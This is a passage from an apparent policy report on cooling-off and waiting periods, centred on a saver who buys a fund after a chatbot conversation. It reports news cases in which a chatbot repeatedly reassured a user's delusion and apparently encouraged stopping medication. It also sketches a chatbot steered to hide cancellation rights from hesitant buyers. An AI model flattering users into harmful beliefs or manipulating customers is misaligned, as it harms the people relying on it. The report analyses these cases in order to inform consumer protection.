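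Australia combines a right to cancel with the strictest limits on taking payment among these countries. Under the Australian Consumer Law, buyers have 10 business days to cancel an agreement worth more than A$100 that resulted from an uninvited visit or telephone call. They have three or six months if the seller broke certain rules. During the 10 business days, the seller may not ask for or accept any payment and may not supply services, or goods worth more than A$500. The sale still stands if the buyer does nothing, but a buyer who cancels has no refund to pursue. If the goods are worth more than A$500, the buyer also has nothing to return or grow attached to before deciding.

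Fewer laws make people wait before they buy. French borrowers must wait ten days after receiving a mortgage offer before they can accept it, and the lender has to keep the offer open during that time. Britain requires shorter waits for some insurance sold alongside another product and for people investing in cryptocurrency with a firm they haven't used before.

### The saver's contract in three legal systems

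If the saver from the opening example lived in the United States, she would have no federal right to cancel her investment in the five-year fund. The FTC rule would not cover the sale because it took place entirely online. Even if the company had sent a salesman to her home, the rule's exclusion of securities would probably defeat her claim.

If she lives in the EU, she has 14 days to cancel financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan or a car insurance policy, and 30 days for personal pensions. However, the text adopted by the Council of the EU excludes services whose price depends on market movements during the withdrawal period, such as units in investment funds. This exclusion is sensible because investors could otherwise keep a fund that rose during the fortnight and return one that fell, at the company's expense. But it means she could cancel a €300 insurance policy and not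 an investment of her entire savings in a fund.

EU law gives the saver other protections instead of time to reconsider. Before she signs, the company has to explain the contract in a way that lets her judge whether it suits her. Because it does so through a chatbot, she can ask to speak to a human, but that human works for the same company, and the right helps only if she thinks to use it. The company also has to provide the key information "in good time" before she is bound. If it does so less than a day before, it has to follow up between one and seven days after the sale with a reminder of the right to withdraw. This reminder would reach a borrower at about the right moment, but the saver has no right to withdraw.

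The same text allows national laws that set a period in which a contract may not begin. A government could use such a law to keep her money where it is for a week, but that would help her only if she could also cancel during that week.

Australia's rule about uninvited visits and calls does not help her, because she started the chat and nobody met or telephoned her. But Australian financial services law gives retail investors about two weeks to return many managed funds. The law adjusts the refund for market movements, so an investor who cancels after a 3% fall gets back roughly 97% of what she paid in, less some costs. The right does not apply if too few of the fund's assets can be sold quickly, which is quite possible for a risky fund with a five-year commitment. Even so, the Australian rule weakens the argument for the European exclusion, because legislators can stop investors from cancelling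 at the company's expense without removing the right to cancel.

Australia also bans offers of financial products to retail customers during unsolicited real-time contact, and the ban is worded broadly enough to cover a live written conversation. The offer to the saver probably did not break this ban, because she opened the chat to ask what to do with her savings. It might have been illegal if the company's chatbot had messaged her first.

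The table shows how the general legal right to change one's mind varies with what the chatbot sells or suggests. It leaves out remedies for fraud or faulty products.

| Decision made in the chat | United States (federal law) | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year investment fund | No right | No right | About 14 days if the fund is liquid, with the refund adjusted for market movements |
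| Car insurance | No right | 14 days | 14 days |
| Blender delivered to the home | No right | 14 days from delivery | No right |
| E-book opened at once | No right | Usually lost on opening | No right |
| Donation to a charity | No right | No right | No right |
| Resigning from a job on a chatbot's advice | No right | No right | No right |

Cooling-off laws do not cover donations or personal advice for the same reason. They apply to contracts under which a business supplies something for a price. A donor receives nothing in return. Someone who resigns after asking an assistant whether to do so has not bought anything, so there is no contract to cancel, even though resigning may matter more than any purchase in the table and be harder to undo.

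For ordinary goods, the EU's 14-day right to cancel depends on how the buyer made the contract, regardless of who persuaded them, so it happens to cover online purchases prompted by AI. If a general-purpose assistant persuades a man to buy a blender and he orders it from an unrelated online shop, he can cancel just as if he had found the blender himself. If he instead buys it in a shop the next morning, he has no EU right to cancel, although the persuasion was identical.

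In Australia, the protections could also depend on the medium. If an AI system telephoned a consumer uninvited to sell a A$400 blender, the 10-business-day cooling-off period and the ban on taking payment during it would probably apply, but they would not if the same conversation were typed.

### Rules written for AI systems

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of AI persuasion outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Fines can reach €35 million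 or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban would be hard to apply to the saver's chatbot because it depends on whether the chatbot's technique was manipulative. Losing a good part of £20,000 could well count as significant harm, and she might be able to show that she would otherwise have left the money alone. If the chatbot invented a midnight deadline, she has a case. If it described the company's fund warmly and the alternatives flatly in a line or two, an authority would have to decide whether that was manipulation or ordinary selling, and the act's preamble says that lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The ban also doesn't inform her or give her time, and it requires the kind of test for manipulation that a cooling-off measure makes unnecessary.

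The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would go further into everyday selling. It would turn the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply twelve months after entering into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The central provision for chatbots is Article 10, which would forbid traders from designing or running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Existing EU law has similar bans for online platforms and financial services. A chat window is presumably an interface, but it is less clear whether its design includes the sentences a model writes in it, which are the source of the saver's problem.

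*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes a blacklist of ten deceptive designs, which would leave regulators with less to argue. The banned practices include repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. This ban could matter during a cancellation period, because a chatbot that kept arguing with a customer who wanted to cancel would be doing much the same thing.

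Article 17 covers addictive features, including certain AI interactions, and mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models. Yet 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design had preferred to opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights compares the likely result to cookie banners. The comparison seems apt because an off switch, like a right to cancel, depends on the user to act.

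The proposal also contains rules on AI agents that act for consumers. In a first assessment, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) left open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when such agents are involved. The main provisions they discuss govern how a company may ask for a decision, but do not require a delay before the consumer answers.

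California and New York both have laws on companion chatbots, which companies build for friendship or romance. Of the two, only California's requires chatbots to suggest breaks. Under SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, when an operator knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must show a notice at least every three hours of continued use, suggesting a break and repeating that the chatbot is not human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at the start and then at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human.

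In China, draft measures that the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 would require a prompt to pause every two hours. They would also ban the use of "emotional traps" to push people into unreasonable decisions, and bar providers of emotional companionship from obstructing users who want to leave.

All of these reminders only inform. The user can dismiss one and carry on, and it does not make anything the user has agreed to easier to undo. The reminders would also come too late for the saver, whose conversation lasted fifteen minutes. California's first notice is not due until three hours have passed. California's law also exempts chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, which might cover hers.

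The GUARD Act, a bill that US senators introduced in October 2025, would shorten the interval to 30 minutes. As introduced, it would bar minors from AI companions. It would also make chatbots disclose at regular intervals that they are not human and do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The disclosure about financial services is the most relevant to the saver, and if it came at the start of the chat, she would see it before she signed. It might make her more careful, but she could still sign a minute later.

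### Campaign silence before votes

Election law in some countries requires campaigning to stop before people vote. Singapore has had a Cooling-Off Day since its 2011 general election. Campaigning is banned for the 24 hours before polling day and on polling day itself. When Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong proposed the idea in 2009, he argued that voters needed time to think calmly about the issues after the excitement of the campaign, and that a quiet day would reduce the risk of disorder. The first reason closely resembles the arguments for a cooling-off period in doorstep sales, but here the pause has to come before the decision because voters cannot cancel a vote.

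Other countries also restrict campaigning just before a vote, some more strictly than others. France bans the distribution of campaign messages, including electronic ones, from the start of the day before the vote. Australia bans election advertising on television and radio, but not online, from the end of the Wednesday before a Saturday election. Many Australians have already voted by then. Such a law would probably be unconstitutional in the United States. In Mills v. Alabama (1966), the Supreme Court overturned a state law under which prosecutors had charged a newspaper editor for an election-day editorial urging people to vote a certain way.

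Campaign silence avoids a drawback that Grossmann identified in compulsory waits. The election takes place on the same day with or without the silence, so even voters who made up their minds months ago are not delayed. This works because everyone chooses on a date fixed in advance. The saver can buy her fund at any time, so an equivalent law would have to set a date for each buyer after the conversation, which amounts to a waiting period, and keep the chatbot quiet until then. None of the consumer laws described here requires such silence from the seller.

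Singapore's ban on campaigning on Cooling-Off Day also has gaps that matter more now that voters can consult an AI system. It exempts news reports and private individuals who share their own political views online without payment, and it mainly targets parties, candidates and others who campaign or publish election advertising. If a voter privately asks a general-purpose assistant that day which party has the better housing policy, the answer probably does not count as campaigning, even if it changes her vote.

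## Surveys, sales records and case reports: do buyers cancel?

A right to cancel protects buyers who use it, and it may protect others if fear of cancellations makes sellers behave better. Case reports show how individual buyers miss the deadline. Surveys give a rough idea of how many people cancel and why others don't.

### Buyers who stayed in the contract

At the FTC's 1971 hearings, Christian White of the Public Interest Research Group described a magazine salesman who had come to his home in Philadelphia. White refused twice, and each time the salesman restarted his pitch. White finally agreed, mainly to get the man out of his living room, after hearing that he could cancel whenever he liked. When he read the contract and tried to cancel, the company threatened his credit rating, and the office address it had given him turned out to be false. Sovern also reproduces an encyclopaedia company's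 script in which the seller first denies being a salesman, then offers a $489 set free in return for a letter of praise. The seller says the family need only pay 9 cents a day for ten years, or about $330 in total, to keep the set up to date, and then steers them into paying it all within two years.

Similar selling was still happening in Australia more than forty years later. The Consumer Action Law Centre's *Knock it off!* (2017) collects nineteen cases from three community legal centres in Victoria, ten of them about solar panels. One salesman spent hours with a man who was having chemotherapy, told him a low price was good for that day only, and kept phoning his manager to lower it further. The man later found that similar panels cost A$6,000 less. Another salesman told a disabled woman his special offer was open to only ten properties in her suburb. A 72-year-old pensioner signed up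 for panels costing A$8,695 to get rid of a salesman who had let himself into the house and refused to leave.

Australian law gives buyers ten business days to cancel such sales. At least five of the households said nobody had told them this. In five cases the seller left no copy of the contract or its terms, and two companies installed the panels before the ten days were over. One woman tried to cancel too late. In four other cases, people learned only afterwards that they had supposedly agreed to something. One of them, a refugee who could not read, had signed papers for a "free" laptop and ended up with more than A$26,000 in course loans.

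Two buyers cancelled in time, but it did not help them. An energy company accepted one woman's cancellation on the sixth day, but a debt collector pursued her four years later for more than A$450. A pensioner rang his salesman on the evening of the sale and on each of the next two days without getting an answer. When he reached the company's office, still within the ten days, the company told him he was too late. The installers arrived soon afterwards, and he let them in because he thought he had lost his chance to cancel.

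A seller who obeyed the law would have helped most of these buyers more than extra days to cancel. The Consumer Action Law Centre therefore prefers a confirm-later rule, which would protect buyers even if the salesperson never told them about it. Some of the failures are less likely in an online sale, where a company can email the contract automatically and a withdrawal button can record the time of cancellation. The cases show how the right to cancel can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because they come from legal centres, which mostly meet people whose purchases have gone wrong.

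### How many buyers cancel

Sellers report very few cancellations. Sovern summarises a 1969 study in the *Yale Law Journal* of a Connecticut law that gave buyers one day to cancel. Only seven of the forty or so dealers who responded said any customer had cancelled under the law, and only two of those seven had seen it happen more than three times. No client had asked legal aid lawyers for advice within the day. The Yale researchers thought the period was too short, because most buyers do not reconsider a purchase until the goods arrive.

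The FTC's rule gave buyers three business days to cancel. In 1981 Walker Research interviewed 112 executives of direct-selling companies for the FTC, and 100 of them estimated how many contracts their customers had cancelled within three days. By their estimates, customers cancelled about 0.3% of all contracts, but the rate varied widely between companies. Among the 47 companies that reported any cancellations, the average rate was 6%, and seven companies lost a fifth or more of their sales. About a third of the executives did not know whether any customers had cancelled, or said that their distributors handled cancellations.

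In Sovern's own 2010 survey, his assistants called 1,875 businesses, nearly all of them home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35% said nobody ever cancelled within three days, and another 29% put the rate below 1%. Only 3% reported a rate of 10% or more. Sovern could not include businesses that sold only door to door, because they had become so rare. He also suspects that the sellers who answered treat their customers better than those who refused.

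Surveys of buyers give less consistent results. The Public Sector Research Group questioned more than 1,400 American consumers for the FTC in 1981, and none had used the cooling-off rule. About 16% had bought something from a doorstep seller in the previous year, 31% at a sales party in someone's home, and 12% from a salesperson at work.

In contrast, Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) found that cancelling was fairly common. Its researchers telephoned 1,500 people in 2008 and estimated that 43% of Victorians had bought something with a cooling-off period in the past two years and that 8% had cancelled such a purchase. So nearly one buyer in five had cancelled at least once. This is compatible with Walker's 0.3% because Walker's figure is a share of contracts and the Victorian one is a share of people. Someone who signed six contracts in two years and cancelled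 one counts as a canceller in the Victorian survey. More than twice as many people said they had cancelled something, but the researchers cautiously left out those who might have been using a warranty or a shop's own refund policy.

The kind of purchase probably explains part of the difference. Gas and electricity contracts made up 59% of the Victorian cancellations, and a household that cancels one has nothing to send back and still has power or gas. Most people cancelled by contacting the seller, and 92% paid nothing to cancel. This fits the blender example, in which the hassle of cancelling mattered more than the number of days allowed.

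### Are most buyers content?

Low cancellation rates may simply mean that most buyers want what they bought. In the Public Sector Research Group's survey, 78% were very satisfied with their purchases and 8% were not satisfied at all. Only seven people had been unhappy before the goods arrived. But 82% of buyers received their goods after the three-day cooling-off period had ended, so most had to decide whether to cancel before they could see what they had bought. Buyers also have a motive to think well of a purchase once they have committed to it, so their later satisfaction is weak evidence that they chose well.

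Low cancellation is a better sign where buyers have had plenty of time before signing. Victorian builders told Consumer Affairs Victoria that the process takes 12 to 15 weeks from the first sales meeting to the final contract, and that 20% to 25% of customers pull out during that time. The builders regarded the five-day right to cancel that follows as largely irrelevant. Retirement village operators must give people the documents at least 21 days before they sign, and none of the operators interviewed could remember a resident cancelling in the three days after signing. Customers who were going to change their minds had already done so. A slow process also brings new information, such as soil test results and firm prices, so time alone does not explain these withdrawals. A saver who signs after 15 minutes with a chatbot has not had that time or information.

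Other Victorian sellers had many customers who wanted to cancel. One company sold wealth-building courses at free seminars, charging A$3,000 to A$6,000 on the day and more than A$7,000 afterwards. Its representative admitted that the excited atmosphere made people buy on impulse. The one time the company promoted its money-back guarantee, about 70% of buyers applied for a refund. This figure is one employee's recollection of one event, and some people may have bought only because they knew they could get their money back. Still, it is so far above the usual 1% or 2% that we can infer little about impulse buyers from the low rates among home improvement contractors.

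### Ignorance and inertia

Buyers who regret a purchase may not know that they can cancel it. In Sovern's survey, 53% of the sellers who gave only a written notice said that customers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told customers about the right in person. Including sellers who put the rate below 1% raises the figures to 80% and 57%. The difference is statistically significant, but the sellers chose whether to mention the right, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of it. One seller said they did not mention the right because doing so might give a customer the idea of cancelling.

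The Victorian results also suggest that hearing about the right to cancel matters. A third of buyers had not known about the cooling-off period when they bought, while 71% of those who cancelled had learned of it from the salesperson. But ignorance can't fully explain why buyers don't cancel. In the American consumer survey, 80% of buyers said they had been told about their right to cancel before they agreed to the purchase, and none of them used it.

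Inertia is harder to measure because a dissatisfied buyer who does nothing looks the same as a contented one. The best direct evidence comes from 28 dissatisfied buyers in the same American survey, 87% of whom had taken no action. Asked why, 63% said they were not dissatisfied enough, 27% thought acting would do no good, 27% did not want to offend the salesperson, and 19% said it was too much trouble. These percentages are based on very few answers, but they suggest that a chatbot's customers would have one less reason to stay in a contract, since they need not worry about offending anyone.

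Some buyers who were unhappy enough to complain to a state agency also missed the deadline. Of the 68 Michigan buyers whose complaints McKaig had counted, only seven had asked the seller to cancel within three business days, although the state already had a cooling-off law. The others may have discovered what was wrong only after the goods arrived or the bills came. If so, they let the deadline pass because they did not yet know enough, rather than because they were content or inert.

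In the Victorian survey, nearly half of the people who cancelled did so within three days of signing, while others waited until the cooling-off period was about to end. A deadline seems to prompt some people to decide, so some of those who cancelled on day nine might have cancelled in time under a three-day limit. This also suggests that a reminder shortly before the deadline would be worth testing.

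Sellers can also talk customers out of cancelling. An introduction agency in Victoria, which finds partners for single people, said that about three clients a month changed their minds, but that only one in three of them cancelled after staff addressed their concerns. Another agency rang clients as soon as their cancellation arrived. Clients who are talked into staying have overcome inertia and then been persuaded again, but a survey would count them among the buyers who kept their contracts. Phoning every wavering customer takes staff time, but a company's chatbot could reply to all of them within seconds.

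### Have sellers already changed?

Few buyers would need to cancel if the law had ended high-pressure selling, but sellers' survey answers suggest that it did not. Sellers have a reason to change only if cancellations cost them something, as in Inderst and Ottaviani's model of sales advice. In Sovern's survey, 65% of sellers said that the right to cancel had cost them nothing, and another 18% said very little. Costs that small seem unlikely to have changed how they sold. Similarly, only 4% of the Walker executives said that the FTC's rule had ended high-pressure selling at their own company, although 17% thought it had done so in the industry.

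The cancellation rules may have required little that many of these sellers weren't already doing. About 90% of the dealers in the Yale study said they had let customers cancel before Connecticut required it. Among the Walker executives who knew how their companies had operated before the FTC's rule, 81% said their companies had also allowed cancellation, and most of those companies had allowed more than three days. Neither survey would include sellers who relied on pressure and went out of business because of the rules, so this evidence can't rule out some deterrence.

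Two Victorian companies reacted differently when cancellations became expensive. A telecommunications company found that 20% of its customers were cancelling while its sales teams used the cooling-off period as a reason to sign immediately. It told the teams to stop doing this, and the rate fell to 5%. Presumably many of the doubtful customers no longer signed, which is what supporters of cooling-off laws would want. The seminar company received refund requests from about 70% of its buyers, but it kept its sales method and stopped promoting the guarantee. One introduction agent picked out the clients who seemed likely to change their minds, charged them a A$1,000 joining fee and had them sign a request for work to start immediately, which got around the limit on what the agent could keep if they cancelled.

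The second kind of reaction would be easy to automate. A company can see from a chat which customers hesitate, and could instruct its chatbot to mention the right to cancel only where the law requires it, or to offer doubtful customers an immediate start. Its cancellation rate would then fall even though neither its products nor its sales methods had improved. A regulator who saw only the rate could not distinguish this company from one whose rate fell because it had begun to give honest advice.

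These explanations can all be true in different markets. Buyers' contentment explains the results for builders and retirement villages well. Buyers' ignorance and inertia, and sellers who obstruct cancellation, fit the doorstep cases better. Deterrence has the least support, because most of the sellers surveyed hardly noticed the rule.

### Costly decisions after talking to a chatbot

Much of the evidence about real harm from decisions people make with AI systems still consists of individual stories. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who had spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he sent warnings to government agencies. He asked the chatbot more than fifty times whether the idea was real, and it kept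 reassuring him. He stopped believing it after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. That November he sued OpenAI in California, alleging harm to his finances, reputation and mental health.

Two months before the report on Brooks, the same newspaper had described Eugene Torres, a New York accountant who stopped taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication on ChatGPT's advice and cut himself off from friends and family. In the same year, American doctors reported in a medical journal that a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet had bought sodium bromide online after consulting ChatGPT. He used it instead of table salt for three months, until he was poisoned badly enough to need hospital treatment. The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not tell exactly what it had advised.

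The cases do not show that a delay would have helped any of the three men. Brooks's belief lasted for three weeks while he kept talking to the chatbot, so he could have been just as convinced after a fourteen-day wait. He needed a second opinion, which he could have asked for on the first day. The man who bought the bromide would still have been happy with it long after any right to return it had expired. A compulsory wait might have given Torres's family or doctor a chance to step in before he gave up his medication, but we cannot tell from the reports whether it would have.

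As far as the reports show, nobody had paid or instructed the chatbot to recommend what the three people did, so their choices weren't steered either. Reporters and courts also hear mainly about decisions that turned out badly. Suppose 1,000 people resign from their jobs after long talks with a chatbot and 20 of them bitterly regret it. A few of the 20 may end up in a newspaper, but nobody counts the other 980, including any who were right to leave but would have stayed if they had been made to wait. To find out what a delay does, researchers need to compare people who had to wait with similar people who did not.

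## Natural experiments: what compulsory waits did

When a law makes people wait and fewer of them go ahead, some have changed their minds. Others still want to go ahead but never come back, and some go to a seller or place the law does not cover. All three reduce the count, but supporters of waiting periods intend only the first.

Rule-makers tend to expect waiting to make others more careful. Grossmann asked Americans to set limits for a stranger who could open up to 25 boxes, each worth $20, one of which would wipe out all the winnings. The participants expected the stranger to open fewer boxes after a day's wait. But those who could impose the wait allowed no more boxes than those who could not, so they treated the wait as an extra restriction. The experiment measured what rule-makers believe about waiting, and the field evidence for that belief is mixed.

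### GAP insurance in British car showrooms

The sale most like the saver's is that of guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, which British car dealers used to sell on the spot. If a car is stolen or destroyed in a crash, the motor insurer pays only what the car was worth that day. GAP insurance covers the difference between that payment and the price of the car, or the debt still owed on it. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, reported that only about £10 of every £100 that dealers' customers paid for GAP insurance was paid out in claims. It also found that 59% of these customers had not thought of buying it before the day of the sale.

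From 1 September 2015, dealers had to give customers written information, including that other companies sold GAP insurance, and wait two clear days before completing the sale. A customer in a hurry could contact the dealer and finish the purchase a day after first hearing about it.

Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018) assessed the rule for the FCA in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*. Dealers sold 1,012,000 GAP policies in the year before the rule, 946,000 in the year after and 996,000 in the year after that. These falls of 6% and 2% from the pre-rule level probably understate the rule's effect, because far more people were buying cars on credit, which should have raised demand. The researchers therefore compared GAP insurance with tyre and wheel cover, which the same dealers sold without a compulsory wait. They assumed that without the rule, sales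 of the two would have followed the same trend, as they had before 2015. On that assumption, the rule reduced dealers' GAP sales by 19%, with a margin of error from 16% to 23%.

The FCA's *Technical Annex to Evaluation Paper 18/1* (2018) discusses a weakness in this estimate. Dealers who could no longer close a GAP sale on the spot may have pushed wheel cover instead, which would make the rule's effect look larger than it was. The FCA found no evidence that they did, but the risk matters because wheel policies in the data rose by 35%, from about 159,000 in the two years before the rule to 214,000 in the two years after. GAP policies rose by about 5%. Most of the estimated effect is therefore growth in wheel cover that GAP insurance did not match, and the estimate would shrink if the rule had caused some of that growth.

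Most of the customers that dealers lost seem to have bought no GAP insurance at all. Companies that sold it separately from the car, usually for about half the price, increased their sales from 61,000 to 96,000 a year. Even if every extra customer came from a dealer, that accounts for only 8% to 13% of the sales that dealers lost. The FCA had expected about 70% of those sales to move elsewhere.

It is harder to say whether the customers who didn't buy had reconsidered. A 2018 survey of 1,000 car buyers included a small group who had meant to buy GAP insurance, remembered a delay and ended up without a policy. Around 40% of them said they had changed their minds, but the survey can't separate the effect of the two-day wait from that of the written information. Other answers suggest that many customers hardly noticed the wait. Nearly half of those who bought the insurance from a dealer had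 decided to do so before they bought the car, and 63% believed they had completed the purchase on the day the dealer first mentioned it.

Claims offer a better test. If the people who dropped out were mainly those who did not need the cover, the remaining customers should claim more. First-year claims rose by about a quarter, from 2.5% to 3.1% of what dealers' customers paid. But claims had been rising before the rule, and they rose by a similar proportion, from 2.0% to 2.5%, on policies sold separately, where nobody had to wait. This gives little reason to think that the wait removed unsuitable sales more often than suitable ones.

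Among the remaining customers, the share who compared offers rose from 17% in a 2014 survey to 45% in 2018, although the two surveys recruited people differently. Dealers' prices were only 2% to 3% lower than they would otherwise have been, and even that estimate is fragile. The wait had probably prevented many sales, but GAP insurance was still poor value. In February 2024 the FCA announced that insurers had agreed to pause sales because only 6% of premiums was going to claims.

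If the saver's chatbot had the same effect as a car dealer, about four in five of its sales would still go through after a two-day wait. The share could be higher in her case because she would still have the chatbot during the wait, whereas a car buyer goes home without the dealer. But she also has far more at stake than the few hundred pounds a GAP policy costs, so she might use the two days better, which could lower the share.

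### Add-on insurance in Australia and crypto in Britain

Australia has required a longer wait for a wider range of products since October 2021. Under its deferred sales model, a company that sells somebody a car, a loan or a holiday must wait four days before selling them insurance to go with it, unless that type of insurance is exempt. The exemptions were due to expire on 5 October 2026, and the Australian Treasury asked the public for evidence on whether to continue them. In July 2026 it published draft regulations that would extend them to 2031 and asked whether to exempt any more products, as Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported.

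The exempt products could serve as a comparison group, whereas Britain had to use wheel cover. Researchers could check whether sales of deferred products fell further than sales of exempt ones, and whether the customers who still bought deferred products claimed more often. Without the claims data, even a large fall in sales would leave the same doubt that remains about the British rule.

Britain's wait for crypto investors is shorter but applies entirely online. Since 8 October 2023 (January 2024 for firms that asked for more time), people new to a crypto firm have had to wait at least 24 hours after asking to see an offer they can act on before they can see it. The firm must then ask whether they want to continue or leave, and give both options equal prominence.

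The FCA's *Assessing firms' compliance with 'back end' cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) describes visits to a sample of firms to check how they applied the rule. All of them imposed the 24-hour wait, but several did not offer a clear choice to leave at the end or made leaving less prominent, and some never explained why the customer had to wait. Some let customers deposit money during the wait without first telling them that they would be charged a fee to withdraw it. A customer who would lose part of a £500 deposit by leaving is no longer making a fresh decision on the second day. Because the officials were checking compliance, we cannot tell from their findings how many people dropped out or whether those people were better off.

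In a consultation that led to final rules in June 2026, some firms complained that the requirements created too much friction for new customers, and several wanted exemptions for widely traded currencies such as bitcoin. The FCA exempted stablecoins issued in Britain, which are meant to hold a steady value, but kept the wait for other crypto. It argued that there was little evidence that treating currencies differently would benefit consumers.

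This rule could apply to a chatbot almost unchanged, and the compliance visits show what problems the rule's designers would have to watch for. The 24-hour wait restricts the offer but not the conversation, so a chatbot could keep selling throughout. On day two, the company could also have the chatbot show the customer a prominent button to continue and a small grey link to leave.

### Holds on suspicious payments

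Fraud victims often have a persuader who keeps talking to them during the wait, as the saver would. In what banks call authorised fraud, customers send the money themselves because a criminal has convinced them they are investing, helping a partner or obeying the police. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect this kind of fraud.

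According to the trade body UK Finance, victims lost £257.5 million to authorised fraud in the first half of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell by 8%. These figures do not show whether the holds worked. Three weeks before banks gained this power, a separate rule began requiring them to refund most victims, which gave them a new reason to stop such payments by any means. There is also no comparison group of similar payments that banks let through. A useful evaluation would count how many held payments customers cancelled and how many of those were going to criminals.

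Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who refuses to believe that they are being defrauded. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. Since October 2025, the major banks have also held for 24 hours, or rejected, transfers that would take more than half the money out of a large account within a day. Scam losses in Singapore fell by 12.6% to S$456.4 million in the first half of 2025, before either measure was in force, so the fall can't be credited to them.

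A police order stops the payment even if the victim still wants to make it, while officers and relatives try to talk them out of it. The order's length suggests that legislators did not expect one night to be enough while the criminal is still in contact with the victim. Victims may also pay from another bank or in cash, so counting blocked transfers would overstate what the holds achieve.

Banks and police can offer the customer another view during the wait, which would also help people persuaded by an AI system. But a British bank needs a reason to suspect fraud before it can delay a payment. The saver's payment would look normal, because she would be paying a lawful investment company for a product that exists. Singapore's 24-hour rule doesn't require suspicion, because it depends on the share of the account being transferred out. That approach would suit her better, but the rule covers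 only accounts holding at least S$50,000, and her £20,000 is well below that.

### Handguns

Several American states make people wait between buying a handgun and collecting it. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared states that introduced or repealed such waits between 1970 and 2014 with states that did not. They estimated that the waits reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. A second comparison, based on a federal law that temporarily imposed a five-day wait on some states in 1994, also pointed to fewer gun homicides.

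Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) used a similar method in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, with data from 1990 to 2013. They found that delays reduced gun suicides by 2% to 5% but had no statistically significant effect on homicides. The evidence on suicide is therefore stronger than the evidence on homicide, which seems to depend on the years and statistical controls researchers choose. Both studies are limited by the fact that states rarely change one gun law in isolation. A state that introduces a wait may also tighten background checks, or its deaths may already be falling.

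Edwards and colleagues also checked whether people used other methods instead, and found no statistically significant increase in suicides without a gun. This makes it less likely that the delay merely changed how people died. The result is consistent with a temporary crisis that eased before the buyer could collect the gun, as Loewenstein and colleagues' account of hot and cold states would predict. But we cannot tell from state death rates whether any particular buyer felt better by the fifth day or simply didn't go back to the shop.

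Koenig and Schindler (2023), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, studied handgun sales during a surge in US gun demand in late 2012, which followed a presidential election and a school shooting. Sales rose less in states with a purchase delay. Buyers who firmly wanted a handgun could still get one a few days later in those states, so some of the extra demand elsewhere was probably impulsive. However, the sales figures do not show whether people who didn't buy had reconsidered or were put off by having to make a second trip.

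The handgun studies show that a wait can do a great deal of good even if nearly everyone returns to complete the purchase. Very few handgun buyers intend to kill themselves or somebody else, so a law could save lives with little visible effect on sales. Similarly, a delay might be worthwhile when a distressed person decides on a drastic step with a chatbot late at night, even if 99 in 100 users went ahead the next day. This argument depends on the state of mind being brief, and the saver's belief in the fund could easily last longer than five days.

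### Divorce

In the studies of divorce, the waits are longer and people have usually considered the decision for months. Korean courts introduced waits at different times, so Lee (2013), in *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-Off Period on Divorce*, could compare courts with and without one. He concluded that the wait reduced divorce. This comparison is better than most, but couples who dropped their applications may have reconciled or may have separated without divorcing.

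In January 2021, China introduced a national waiting period for couples who agree to divorce and register it with the civil authorities. After applying, they wait 30 days, during which either can withdraw. Under this confirm-later rule, both must then return in person within the next 30 days to confirm, or the application lapses.

Registered divorces fell by 43%, from 3.74 million in 2020 to 2.14 million in 2021. The fall is hard to interpret, partly because the rule applied nationwide at once, leaving no region for comparison. Couples had also rushed to avoid the wait, registering about 1.06 million divorces in the last quarter of 2020 and only 296,000 in the first quarter of 2021. The pandemic disrupted both years. Some couples went to court, where the 30-day rule does not apply. Courts handled about 600,000 divorces in 2020 and about a million in 2023. That increase equals more than a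 third of the fall in registered divorces between 2020 and 2023, although couples may have gone to court for other reasons too.

A divorce that never happened does not necessarily mean that the couple changed their minds. One partner can stop the process by not attending on the appointed day, so the register may leave out people who still want a divorce as much as ever. The saver's purchase needs nobody else's consent, but a confirm-later rule for joint savings or a family home could also let one partner block the other's decision. A regulator would then have to decide whether a partner's refusal counts as protection from the chatbot or as interference.

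The rush at the end of 2020 also shows how advance notice of a delay can distort estimates of its effect. If the law gave six months' notice of a waiting period for investments sold by chatbots, companies could tell customers to sign before it began. Sales would jump and then collapse, so comparing the months before and after the start date would exaggerate the effect.

### Abortion

Many American states have made women wait between receiving counselling and having an abortion. Some of these states also required an extra journey and others did not, so studies of the laws help to separate the effect of time from that of effort. The studies do not involve sales or commercial persuaders.

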